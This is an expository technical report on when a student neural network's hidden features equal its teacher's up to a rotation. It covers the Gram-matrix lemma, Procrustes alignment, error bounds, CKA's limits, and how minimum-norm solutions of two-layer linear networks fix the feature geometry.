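# When a Student Network's Hidden Features Match Its Teacher's up to an Orthogonal Transformation

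## What does it mean for a student network to have learned its teacher's features?

In neural network theory, a student-teacher setup consists of two networks. The teacher has fixed weights, while the student starts from its own weights and trains until its outputs match the teacher's on the same inputs. It is easy to check that the outputs match, but the student often computes different intermediate quantities to reach them. In some cases, though, one can prove that the student's internal features equal the teacher's except for an orthogonal transformation, which is a rotation or reflection that preserves lengths and angles.

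A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. If we split the network at an inner layer, the first part turns an input x into a vector h(x) of hidden features, with one entry for each neuron in that layer. Many papers call this vector a "representation". The second part, the readout, turns h(x) into the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses the simplest network that can be split this way, a two-layer linear network without nonlinear functions, whose features are h = W1x and whose output is W2h.

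### Why theorists use a known teacher

The teacher-student set-up comes from the statistical physics of learning. *Statistical physics of inference* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2015) traces it to a 1989 paper by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida on the perceptron, a single neuron that sorts patterns into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. The theorist draws teacher weights at random, labels many patterns with them, and works out how well a student could recover the weights from the patterns and labels alone.

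The teacher-student set-up is useful because the right hidden features are known. They are in the teacher's W1, so anyone can compare a student's features with them, whereas nobody can write down the right features for photographs or text. Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, gives another reason to use a teacher, which is that guarantees covering arbitrary data are hard to prove and may be a poor model of real, structured data, while a teacher's labels have structure by construction. Zdeborová and Krzakala acknowledge that the set-up simplifies the problem people usually face, since traditional statistics would not normally assume that anyone knows the model behind the data.

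The teacher-student setup is still used for this kind of controlled comparison. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) used it to test a method that picks out a layer's informative neurons without using labels. They paired a teacher of two hidden neurons with a student of ten, so that they could tell which student neurons were copies of which teacher neuron and check the method's choices.

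Engineers also use the word "teacher" in distillation, where it means a large pre-trained network whose outputs are used to train a small one. Tian views both networks as students whose common teacher is an inaccessible process behind the data.

### A running example

The three networks below all compute the map that sends (x1, x2) to (4x1, x2). Here diag(a, b) is the matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b.

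| Network | First layer W1 | Hidden features | Readout W2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | diag(2, 1) | (2x1, x2) | diag(2, 1) | (4x1, x2) |
| Student A | rows (0, −1) and (2, 0) | (−x2, 2x1) | rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0) | (4x1, x2) |
| Student B | diag(4, 1) | (4x1, x2) | identity | (4x1, x2) |

Student A is the teacher with its hidden layer rotated by 90 degrees. Its readout undoes this rotation and then applies the teacher's readout. Student B does all the stretching in its first layer and none in its readout.

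Both students can be built from the teacher in the same way. Braun and colleagues note that replacing W1 by QW1 and W2 by W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. For student A, Q is the quarter turn, and for student B, it is diag(2, 1). Every student with two hidden neurons that matches the teacher's output arises this way. If a student's weights satisfy W2W1 = diag(4, 1), then its W1 must be invertible, and Q = W1 diag(1/2, 1) maps the teacher's features to the student's.

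Student A preserves the distances and angles between the teacher's hidden features, but student B does not. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have teacher features (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are √5 ≈ 2.2 apart. The distance is also √5 in A, but it is √17 ≈ 4.1 in B. The angle between the features of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 26.6 degrees in the teacher and in A, but 14.0 degrees in B. Shrinking all of B's features by a common factor would not restore the teacher's distances and angles, because B has stretched only one axis.

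Comparing features coordinate by coordinate can be misleading in real language models as well as toy networks. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, took activations from the twelfth layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, and rotated them in their 896-dimensional space. The squared difference between the original and rotated features reached about 700,000, even though the rotation lost no information. The next layer could in principle undo the rotation, but in a real language model it can do so exactly only for some rotations, because learned scaling factors for individual coordinates sit between the features and the weights that read them.

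### How close can the match be?

Whether two networks have "the same features" therefore depends on which transformations we ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six groups of transformations under which researchers commonly treat two sets of features as equivalent. Two of these, shifting all features by a constant vector and multiplying them all by one positive number, are easy to remove beforehand by centring and normalising. The other four can be ordered from strictest to loosest, with exact equality before them and no match after them.

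In the strictest sense, a student has learned its teacher's features when each of its hidden neurons equals the teacher's neuron in the same position. The student's seventh neuron, for example, responds to whatever the teacher's seventh neuron responds to.

A looser standard is that the neurons match up to permutation and sign. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, and so is each neuron's sign. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object's horizontal position, which a feature might measure from left to right or from right to left. An inspector would have to search for each teacher neuron, but would find it. Student A meets this standard because its features −x2 and 2x1 are the teacher's two neurons in swapped order, one of them with a minus sign. This match depends on the angle of rotation,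 which is 90 degrees here. If the hidden layer were rotated by 45 degrees instead, the features would be (2x1 − x2)/√2 and (2x1 + x2)/√2. Both neurons would then respond to both inputs, and neither would resemble a neuron in the teacher.

The 45-degree student matches its teacher only up to a rotation. In this report, "rotation" means any orthogonal transformation (a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I), including reflections, permutations and sign changes. Such maps preserve inner products and distances between examples, as *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out. Someone inspecting the student therefore can't see the teacher's individual neurons, but can still see the geometry of its features: which inputs lie close together, which form clusters, and how many directions the features vary along and by how much. The next section covers how to test for such a match from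 data, with Gram matrices or Procrustes alignment. How much the loss of the neurons matters depends on whether they individually meant anything. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and a rotation would destroy the axes that made those embeddings readable.

The next kind of match is up to an invertible linear map, which may stretch and shear the features. Student B matches the teacher in this way. Such a map need not preserve distances or angles, so if one pair of inputs is more similar than another in the teacher's features, the same may not be true in the student's. The map does preserve everything a linear readout could extract. If some weighted sum of the teacher's features detects a property of the input, then some other weighted sum of the student's features detects it equally well.

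Researchers have disagreed over whether matching up to an invertible linear map is close enough. Klabunde and colleagues report one argument that it is: a linear layer placed directly afterwards could reverse any such map without altering the network's behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that it is not, partly because training is sensitive to the difference. If the random starting weights are rotationally symmetric, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of training trajectories, but an arbitrary linear map does. Also, once a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, all full-rank sets of features count as equivalent, so the comparison is uninformative. The case against seems stronger to me for anyone who wants to interpret distances.

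In the weakest case, the student's outputs match the teacher's, but their hidden features have no useful relation. An inspector who studies the student's hidden layer then learns only about that student. For example, Braun and colleagues built a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy of categories, even though its hidden features, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

The ladder breaks down if neurons can be rescaled individually. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call two networks strongly aligned when their neurons match up to order and individual scale, and weakly aligned when an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) connects them. They wrote the definition for nonlinear networks, but it can be applied to the running example. Student B passes the strong test because its neurons are the teacher's own with one at double strength, even though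 the doubling changes the geometry. The 45-degree student fails the test despite having the teacher's geometry. A student can therefore have the teacher's neurons without its geometry, or the reverse. In linear networks, we can realistically hope only for matching geometry, because many different bases span the same space and so, as Tian observes, student neurons do not pair off with teacher neurons. In nonlinear networks they can, as a later section explains.

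Some networks have complex-valued features, numbers with a size and a phase. The counterpart of an orthogonal transformation is then a unitary map, a matrix U for which U*U = I, where U* is the transpose of U with every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. When U is real, this is the condition for U to be orthogonal. A unitary map can shift the phase of a single complex feature by any angle, while an orthogonal map can at most change the sign of a single real feature.

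### What a proof has to cover

A theorem about features applies to every student that its assumptions permit. Nelson and colleagues formalise this by considering all the weight settings that minimise the expected loss. The features are identifiable up to a group of transformations if, for any two of these settings, some member of the group maps one network's features to the other's. A weaker version allows an error of at most ε. In the running example, where the student so far only has to produce the right output, the features are identifiable up to an invertible linear map. They are not identifiable up to a rotation, because B is a counterexample.

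*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) stresses that identifiability in this sense is a property of a class of models. Actual networks attain it only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, so a student that stopped training early can fail to learn its teacher's features even where the theorem holds.

Nearly every such theorem involves two conditions, realisability and dimension matching. A problem is realisable if some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's function exactly. The simplest way to ensure this is to give both networks the same architecture, as *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) does with two-layer networks of k hidden neurons each. Dimension matching means that the student's hidden layer has as many dimensions as the teacher's features occupy. Without it, "equal up to a rotation" has no literal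 meaning, because a square rotation matrix cannot map two-dimensional features to three-dimensional ones.

Neither condition implies the other. A linear student with three hidden neurons can reproduce diag(4, 1), but it has one more hidden dimension than the map needs. A student with two hidden neurons that pass their sums through the S-shaped function tanh has the right number of dimensions but cannot reproduce the map exactly, because its outputs level off for large inputs and the target's do not. Tian and Mele and colleagues deliberately study students wider than their teachers, so when theorists relax the condition on width, they tend to keep realisability.

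### Agreeing with other students and agreeing with the teacher

Suppose ten students train on the running example from different starting weights and all end up as student B. Their features agree perfectly with one another, but none of them has the teacher's geometry. Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, which means that repeated training runs yield the same features up to the chosen group, from structural identifiability, which means that the features match a particular target. In their work the target is a hidden quantity in the process that generated the data, and here it is the teacher's h(x).

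If each student's features match the teacher's up to a rotation, then the students' features also match each other's up to a rotation, because following one student's rotation to the teacher and reversing another's connects the two students. The converse requires the teacher's own weights to be among the solutions under study. They are when the student has the teacher's architecture and zero error is the only requirement, so the two claims are then equivalent. The claims differ when a theorem or the training procedure favors certain zero-error solutions and the teacher is not one of them. If the teacher in the example had student B's weights, and training always produced (2x1, x2) up to a rotation, the students would match each other but not the teacher.

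Most experimental evidence concerns agreement among students, since ordinary datasets come without a teacher to inspect. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained ten small convolutional networks on each of two image collections, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and looked for a shared set of features that orthogonal maps could turn into each network's own. At the last hidden layer, the shared features accounted for 91% of the variance on CIFAR10 and 89% on CIFAR100. The fit was worse in early layers and in ResNet18, a deeper network. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained ResNet-18 networks using successively looser matches. The average mismatch, as a fraction of the diameter of the feature space, was 0.382 after the best permutation, 0.206 after the best rotation with a common rescaling, and 0.175 after the best linear map.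 Most of the improvement comes with the rotation, and also allowing stretching and shearing adds little. This is good evidence that separate runs arrive at nearly the same geometry, though it doesn't show whether that geometry is the right one.

Students A and B both reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly, in a realisable problem and with a hidden layer of the right width, so these conditions cannot distinguish them. To show that a student has learned the teacher's features, a theorem needs further assumptions that rule out B and leave only A and the other rotations of the teacher.

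## When do two sets of features differ only by a rotation?

In the running example, the matrices are small enough to see that student A's hidden features are a rotated copy of the teacher's and student B's are not. With two trained networks, we don't know in advance which of infinitely many rotations to look for. We can tell whether one matches without searching by comparing the inner products between each network's feature vectors.

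The inner product u·v of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. When u = v, it equals the squared length of the vector. For two different nonzero vectors, the inner product and the two lengths together determine the angle between them. For n inputs, the inner products of all pairs of feature vectors make up the n × n Gram matrix. If H is the matrix whose rows are the n feature vectors, the Gram matrix is HHᵀ.

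| Network | Features of (1, 0) | Features of (0, 1) | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | diag(4, 1) |
| Student A | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) | diag(4, 1) |
| Student B | (4, 0) | (0, 1) | diag(16, 1) |

The Gram matrix HHᵀ is the same for the teacher and student A, but not for student B. A rotation can change HᵀH, which compares neurons with neurons instead of inputs with inputs. HᵀH is diag(4, 1) for the teacher and diag(1, 4) for student A.

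Two inputs are enough here because the networks are linear. The inner product of the features of x and y is xᵀW1ᵀW1y, so W1ᵀW1 determines all such inner products, and it is the Gram matrix on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a nonlinear network, agreement on some inputs does not guarantee agreement on others, so Han defines a representation only relative to a fixed set of probe inputs.

### The Gram-matrix lemma

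Let h(x) and g(x) be the teacher's and student's feature vectors for an input x, each with d entries. The lemma is that g(x)·g(y) = h(x)·h(y) for every pair of inputs x and y if and only if some orthogonal matrix Q satisfies g(x) = Qh(x) for every x.

One direction is quick. If g(x) = Qh(x), then g(x)·g(y) = h(x)ᵀQᵀQh(y) = h(x)·h(y), because QᵀQ = I.

For the other direction, suppose that all the inner products agree. We have to build Q so that it sends each teacher feature h(x) to the student feature g(x). Because Q is linear, it must also send each weighted sum c1h(x1) + … + ckh(xk) to c1g(x1) + … + ckg(xk). These weighted sums of teacher features make up their span, so Q has only one possible definition there.

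If a vector can be written as two different weighted sums of teacher features, this rule gives the same result for both. Subtracting one sum from the other gives a weighted sum, with weights ci, that is zero for the teacher. The squared length of the student's version is the total of cicj g(xi)·g(xj) over all i and j. Each inner product equals the teacher's, so this total is also the squared length of the teacher's sum, which is zero. The student's version of the difference is therefore zero, so the student's versions of the two original sums are equal.

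The same replacement shows that the rule preserves the inner product of any two vectors in the span. It is therefore an isometry (a linear map that preserves lengths and angles) from the span of the teacher's features onto the span of the student's, so both spans have the same dimension r. The subspaces perpendicular to the two spans then both have dimension d − r. To define Q on the rest of the space, we choose an orthonormal basis for each of these subspaces and have Q send the teacher's basis to the student's, vector by vector. Q then maps an orthonormal basis of the whole space to another, so it is orthogonal.

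Pumir, Singer and Boumal (2019), in *The generalized orthogonal Procrustes problem in the high noise regime*, call this a well-known fact and derive it differently. By a classical theorem, any polynomial in the entries of the features that is unchanged by every rotation is itself a polynomial in the features' inner products. Higher-order rotation-invariant statistics, such as cubic or quartic ones, therefore give no information beyond the Gram matrix.

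For real features, distances are almost as informative as inner products. Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2018), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, note that any two sets of points with the same pairwise distances differ by a rigid transformation, which is a rotation plus a shift. Subtracting each set's average feature vector removes the shift.

For complex features, the inner product is h(x)*h(y), and the same proof gives a unitary map. Equal distances no longer guarantee that such a map exists. For example, the one-dimensional features 1 and i are √2 apart, and so are their conjugates 1 and −i. But no unitary map sends 1 to 1 and i to −i, because the inner product is i for the first pair and −i for the second.

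### What happens when the dimensions differ

The proof uses the equal widths only in its last step, which pairs the leftover directions of the two networks. If the student is wider, it has more leftover directions than the teacher, and the map is an isometry into a larger space. For example, suppose the student has three hidden neurons and features (2x1, x2/√2, x2/√2). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have features (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71), so the Gram matrix is again diag(4, 1). The map from the teacher's features to the student's is the 3 × 2 matrix V with columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/√2, 1/√2). These columns are orthonormal, so VᵀV = I, and Vᵀ turns the student's features back into the teacher's. V is not a rotation, because VVᵀ sends (0, 1, −1) to zero and so is not the identity. If we append a zero to each of the teacher's feature vectors, both networks have three dimensions and the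 lemma applies unchanged.

A student with fewer neurons than the dimension of the span of the teacher's features cannot match them. For example, a single neuron computing ax1 + bx2 gives a Gram matrix with a² and b² on the diagonal and ab off it. To equal diag(4, 1), it would need a² = 4, b² = 1 and ab = 0, which is impossible. In general, the rank of the Gram matrix is the dimension of the span, and a layer of m neurons cannot produce a rank above m. A student can still be narrower than its teacher. A two-neuron student could exactly match the three-neuron network above, because that network's features span only two dimensions.

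In the third case, the layer's features do not span the space, and the rotation exists but is not unique. Suppose we compare the teacher with student A only on the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 0). The teacher's features are (2, 0) and (6, 0), and the student's are (0, 2) and (0, 6). Both a quarter turn and the reflection that swaps the coordinates map the teacher's features to the student's. On the new input (0, 1), the quarter turn gives the student's actual features, (−1, 0), while the reflection gives (1, 0).

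This matters when a layer has more neurons than there are probe inputs. In an 896-dimensional layer, like the one Han rotated, 100 inputs leave at least 796 dimensions in which the rotation is arbitrary. Rotations of a 796-dimensional space have 796 × 795/2 = 316,410 free parameters. A perfect fit on those 100 inputs would therefore be very weak evidence that the same rotation fits other inputs.

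### Finding the rotation

The lemma guarantees that a rotation exists but doesn't give the best one when the match is imperfect. Finding it is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, after the bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed. Let H and G hold the teacher's and student's features as rows, with both networks of width d. We want the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖G − HR‖, where the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Arias-Castro and colleagues give the standard solution:

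1. Compute the d × d matrix HᵀG, which compares each teacher neuron with each student neuron.
2. Take its singular value decomposition, HᵀG = UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal with entries σ1, σ2, … that are never negative.
3. Set R = UVᵀ.

The squared distance expands to ‖G‖² + ‖H‖² − 2 tr(RᵀHᵀG), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so only the last term depends on R. That term equals −2 tr(ZD), where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, so tr(ZD) is at most σ1 + σ2 + …. It reaches this value when Z = I, which means R = UVᵀ. This R therefore minimizes the squared distance, and the minimum is ‖G‖² + ‖H‖² − 2(σ1 + σ2 + …).

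For the teacher and student A, HᵀG has rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0) and singular values 4 and 1. Both feature matrices have squared norm 5, so the squared distance is 5 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 0. For student B, HᵀG is diag(8, 1), the best rotation is the identity, and the squared distance is 5 + 17 − 2 × 9 = 4. Rescaling the teacher's features by the best common factor, 1.8, reduces this only to 0.8.

The expansion also gives the range of possible distances between unaligned features. Han notes that, as R runs over all rotations, the trace ranges from −(σ1 + σ2 + …) to σ1 + σ2 + …. The unaligned squared distance between the teacher and a rotated copy of student A can therefore be anything from 0 to 20.

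Noise can hide the rotation completely. Pumir and colleagues study this problem because it arises in cryo-electron microscopy, which images many copies of a molecule in unknown orientations. In their model, each observation is a rotated copy of the same set of points plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the noise is large enough, no method can reliably recover the individual rotations, but the average of the observations' Gram matrices still converges to the true Gram matrix plus dσ² on the diagonal. Subtracting this term leaves an estimate of the points up to one overall rotation. At high noise, the mean squared error grows as σ⁴/N for N observations, so doubling σ requires sixteen times as many observations for the same error. The same method would work for many students of one teacher if their errors were independent noise of this kind, but training errors may not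 be.

### When the inner products nearly agree

Real networks never match exactly, so we also need to know how far apart the features can be when the Gram matrices differ slightly. Let E = ‖GGᵀ − HHᵀ‖ be the Gram error, D the distance after the best rotation, and s the smallest singular value of H, which measures how far the teacher's features extend in their thinnest direction. Tu, Boczar and colleagues (2015), in *Low-rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Procrustes Flow*, proved that

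D ≤ 1.10 E/s,

where 1.10 stands for 1/√(2(√2 − 1)). They needed the bound to show that gradient descent can recover a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, since the factors of such a matrix are also determined only up to a rotation.

For small errors, Pumir and colleagues lower the constant to about 0.71 (that is, 1/√2) and show that it cannot go any lower. Their argument is short. First rotate the teacher's features into the best alignment with the student's, and let Δ = G − H be the remaining difference, whose norm is D. Then

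GGᵀ − HHᵀ = HΔᵀ + ΔHᵀ + ΔΔᵀ.

The best alignment makes HᵀΔ symmetric, so the first two terms don't cancel each other and their sum has norm at least √2 sD. The last term has norm at most D², which is negligible when D is small. So E is at least roughly √2 sD, and D is at most roughly E/(√2 s). This argument can be made precise when E is at most s²/2, because the bound by Tu and colleagues then rules out a large D.

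The smallest singular value has to appear in the bound. Arias-Castro and colleagues show this with two sets of features that differ only in how far they extend along the last axis, by δ in one and √(δ² + E) in the other. When E = 0.01, the features are 0.005 apart after the best rotation if δ = 1, 0.041 apart if δ = 0.1, and 0.1 apart if δ = 0. The same Gram error thus allows a feature error twenty times larger when the teacher's features don't extend along the last axis than when δ = 1. Arias-Castro and colleagues conjecture that the bound changes smoothly from proportional to E to proportional to √E as the smallest singular value falls to zero.

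With n inputs and centred features, the typical error per input is at most 1.10 times E/n, divided by the teacher's smallest standard deviation in any direction. To certify that the student has every teacher feature, the error in the Gram matrix therefore has to be small compared with the teacher's weakest direction, not just compared with the whole matrix.

### CKA, a single score for similarity

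Researchers often want one number for how similar two layers are, and a common choice is centred kernel alignment (CKA). With centred features H and G, which may have different widths, its linear version is

CKA = ‖GᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ ‖GᵀG‖).

The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between every student neuron and every teacher neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* points out that it also equals tr(HHᵀGGᵀ), the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices. Likewise, ‖HᵀH‖ = ‖HHᵀ‖, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, treated as vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it equals 1 exactly when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. By the lemma, this happens exactly when the centred features match up to a rotation and one common scale factor, or up to an isometry and a scale factor if the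 widths differ.

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are too few to distinguish the students by CKA. With only two inputs, the centred features are v and −v, so all centred Gram matrices are proportional and CKA is always 1. On the four inputs (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), student A still scores 1 against the teacher and student B scores 0.983, which is high for a student that doubled one axis and left the other unchanged.

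Rotating the features leaves CKA unchanged, but applying an invertible linear map in general does not. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* gives two reasons for this choice beyond the arguments about training and layer width in the previous section. First, how much the features vary along each direction carries information. Separately trained networks develop similar large principal components (the directions in which their features vary most), and these dominate the distances between examples. Such distances are useful, for instance in transferring the style of one image to another. Second, an index that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons must ignore every invertible linear map, because the singular value decomposition breaks any such map into a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation.

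Suppose a teacher has features (10x1, x2), where x1 and x2 are uncorrelated with unit variance. One student keeps 10x1 but replaces x2 with unrelated noise of unit variance. Another keeps x2 but replaces 10x1 with unrelated noise of variance 100. Canonical correlation analysis, which is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the features, gives both students a mean squared correlation of 0.5. CKA gives the first student 0.9999 and the second 0.0001.

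CKA is the better measure here if the geometry as a whole is what matters. However, the first student has lost x2 entirely. If the teacher's readout uses only x2, no readout could make this student reproduce the teacher's output, despite its score of 0.9999.

The problem gets worse with more directions, because CKA weights each one by the square of its variance. For example, a teacher might have one direction with variance 100 and a hundred directions with variance 1. A student that keeps only the first direction loses half of the total variance and 100 of the 101 dimensions, but its CKA with the teacher is still 0.995. The Procrustes distance shows the loss much more clearly, at 71% of the norm of the teacher's features.

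CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, so after the best common rescaling, their difference is √(1 − CKA²) times as large as the teacher's Gram matrix. A CKA of 0.99 allows a 14% error. If a teacher has two feature directions and one has a seventh of the variance of the other, a student can drop the weaker direction and still have a CKA of about 0.99. The approximate lemma gives no useful guarantee for directions weaker than that.

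Even so, scores that ignore rotation can detect similarity that a neuron-by-neuron comparison misses. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on a teacher's outputs and control students of the same architecture on ordinary labels, then compared each student's last hidden layer with the teacher's. On images, the distilled students had higher CKA with the teacher than the controls did, especially when training data were scarce. A neuron-by-neuron score, which they could compute only for networks of equal width, showed no consistent pattern. In a small convolutional network, the controls even scored higher on it, at 0.84 against about 0.78 for the distilled students. Rotating the hidden layer can change that score without changing the geometry, so the CKA result is better evidence about whether the geometry matches. It suggests that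 learning from outputs alone moved the image students' dominant directions closer to the teacher's. On language data, though, distilled students often had lower CKA with the teacher than the controls did. Han's experiments with language models, described in a later section, also include networks with a CKA near 0.99 that had lost the teacher's function.

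## How much do a teacher's outputs determine in a linear student, and what reduces the rest to a rotation?

By the Gram-matrix lemma, a two-layer linear student's hidden features match its teacher's up to a rotation exactly when both networks have the same W1ᵀW1. But the teacher's outputs constrain only the product W2W1, so a student can match them and still have a different W1ᵀW1, as student B does in the running example.

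### How much freedom the outputs leave

Suppose the teacher computes Mx, where M is an invertible k × k matrix, and the student has k hidden neurons. As in the running example, replacing W1 by QW1 and W2 by W2Q⁻¹ keeps the fit perfect for any invertible Q. Q has k² free parameters, of which k(k − 1)/2 describe a rotation and the remaining k(k + 1)/2 change the geometry of the features. With two hidden neurons, there is one parameter for the rotation and three for stretching and shearing. With 100 hidden neurons, there are 4,950 for the rotation and 5,050 for the geometry.

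The parameters for the geometry are the distinct entries of the symmetric matrix W1ᵀW1. The outputs don't restrict them, because for any positive definite matrix K, the weights W1 = K^(1/2) and W2 = MK^(−1/2) fit perfectly and have W1ᵀW1 = K. So if we know only that the student reproduces the teacher's outputs, we know almost nothing about the distances between its features, except that different inputs have different features.

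Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, show that deeper linear networks have this freedom separately at each hidden layer. No perfect solution is isolated, and perfect solutions can have arbitrarily large weights. For example, W1 = diag(2000, 1) and W2 = diag(0.002, 1) also reproduce the running example.

### The set of all perfect solutions

An invertible M is a simple case. In real training data, some input directions may never occur, and others may occur without affecting the target. Braun and colleagues describe every solution for arbitrary data, provided that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Let Σxx be the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs and Σyx the average of yxᵀ, where y is the target. The weights reach the lowest possible squared error exactly when W2W1Σxx = Σyx. This error is zero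 if a noiseless teacher supplied the targets and the student can represent the teacher.

The least-squares map from inputs to targets is ΣyxΣxx⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Let USVᵀ be its singular value decomposition, keeping only the r nonzero singular values. Then the hidden features of every solution have the form

h(x) = Q√S Vᵀx + Γ1Pᵢx + Γ2Pᵤx.

- Q√S Vᵀx carries what the task needs. Vᵀx measures the input along the r directions that affect the target, √S stretches each measurement by the square root of its singular value, and Q places the results in the hidden layer. Q can be any matrix with r linearly independent columns.
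- Γ1Pᵢx carries irrelevant information. Pᵢ projects onto the directions that vary in the training inputs but don't affect the target. Γ1 is nearly arbitrary, but if irrelevant information overlaps with what the task needs, it must also appear elsewhere in the hidden layer so that the readout can subtract it.
- Γ2Pᵤx is the response to directions that never occur in the training inputs. It is zero on every training input, and Γ2 is arbitrary.

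In the running example, U and V are the identity and S = diag(4, 1), so the teacher's first layer is √S = diag(2, 1). Q is the same matrix that turned the teacher into each student earlier.

The irrelevant term can dominate the student's hidden features. Suppose the target does not depend on a third input, x3, and a student has hidden features (2x1 + 100x3, x2, 100x3). Its readout subtracts the third neuron from the first, doubles the result, and copies x2, so the output is exactly (4x1, x2). If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the linear CKA between this student and the teacher is 0.0002.

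Braun and colleagues used the same freedom to draw their elephant. Their network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 31 outputs, and it learned to map 16 items, each represented by a random vector, to their places in a tree of categories such as "plant" and "bird". Sixteen random vectors in 16 dimensions are linearly independent, so the first layer can send the items to any 16 feature vectors. If those feature vectors are linearly independent, some readout maps them to the correct targets. Braun and colleagues chose first-layer weights that approximately produced the elephant pattern, fitted a readout, and then trained both layers by gradient descent.

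### Four classes of solution

Braun and colleagues then ask what happens to the features if a solution must also minimise some norm. They distinguish four classes of solutions. In the table, the columns of X are the training inputs, and the norms are Frobenius.

| Class | What it minimises besides the error | Features of a training input x | Inner product of the features of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|
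| General | nothing | Q√S Vᵀx + Γ1Pᵢx | depends on Q and Γ1 |
| Least-squares | ‖W2W1‖² | Q√S Vᵀx + Γ1Pᵢx | depends on Q and Γ1 |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W1X‖² + ‖W2‖² | R√N o(x) | o(x)ᵀN o(y) |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² | R√S Vᵀx | xᵀVSVᵀy |

A least-squares solution must give zero output along input directions that never occurred in training. This constrains the product of the layers' weight matrices, but the hidden features of the training inputs remain as free as in a general solution.

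In the two minimum-norm classes, R replaces Q. R can be any matrix with orthonormal columns, so RᵀR = I and R cancels from every inner product. The data determine everything else, so the features of any two solutions in the same class differ by a rotation, or by an isometry if one hidden layer is wider. For the minimum representation norm, N contains the singular values of the matrix of fitted outputs, which has one column per training input, and o(x) contains the coordinates of x in the corresponding right singular vectors.

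The two minimum-norm classes usually have different geometries. For the minimum representation norm, the Gram matrix of the features is the square root of the Gram matrix of the outputs, so the geometry depends only on the outputs. For the minimum weight norm, it also depends on the arrangement of the inputs. Suppose the running example has just two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 4), with outputs (4, 0) and (0, 4). Minimising the weight norm gives features (2, 0) and (0, 4) up to a rotation, as in the teacher. Minimising the representation norm gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), since the outputs have equal lengths. In the tree of categories, items closer together in the tree had more similar minimum-representation-norm features, while the minimum-weight-norm features also reflected the random input vectors. If the inputs are whitened, the two classes have the same geometry apart from a common scale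 factor.

To see how this affects comparisons between networks, Braun and colleagues simulated random walks through the sets of solutions, changing the weights in small steps while still fitting the training data. The task had 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons, 2 outputs and 4 training examples. The correlation between two networks' tables of feature distances fluctuated unpredictably when the walks involved least-squares solutions, even if both networks computed the same function. It stayed constant between minimum-norm solutions, but was below 1 when one network minimised the representation norm and the other the weight norm. The accuracy of linear regression from one network's features to another's depended mainly on which classes of solution the two networks belonged to, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function.

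### Why balanced weights leave only a rotation

The proof for the minimum weight norm has two steps. The first shows that a solution with the smallest sum of squared weights must be balanced, meaning that W2ᵀW2 = W1W1ᵀ. Both sides are tables with a row and a column for each hidden neuron. Equal diagonal entries mean that each neuron's outgoing and incoming weights have the same sum of squares.

Braun and colleagues derive balance with Lagrange multipliers, but a small change of basis also shows it. Let C = W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ be the imbalance, and let Q = I + εC for a small positive ε. Replacing W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. To first order in ε, the sum of squares of the first layer's weights rises by 2ε tr(CW1W1ᵀ) and that of the second layer's falls by 2ε tr(CW2ᵀW2), so the total changes by −2ε‖C‖². If C is not zero, the same function can therefore be computed by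 weights with a smaller sum of squares, so the original weights were not minimal.

The second step shows that balance determines W1ᵀW1. If W2W1 = M, then

MᵀM = W1ᵀ(W2ᵀW2)W1 = W1ᵀ(W1W1ᵀ)W1 = (W1ᵀW1)².

A positive semidefinite matrix such as MᵀM has exactly one positive semidefinite square root, so W1ᵀW1 = (MᵀM)^(1/2). The outputs determine M, so they now determine every inner product between hidden features and, by the Gram-matrix lemma, determine the features up to a rotation.

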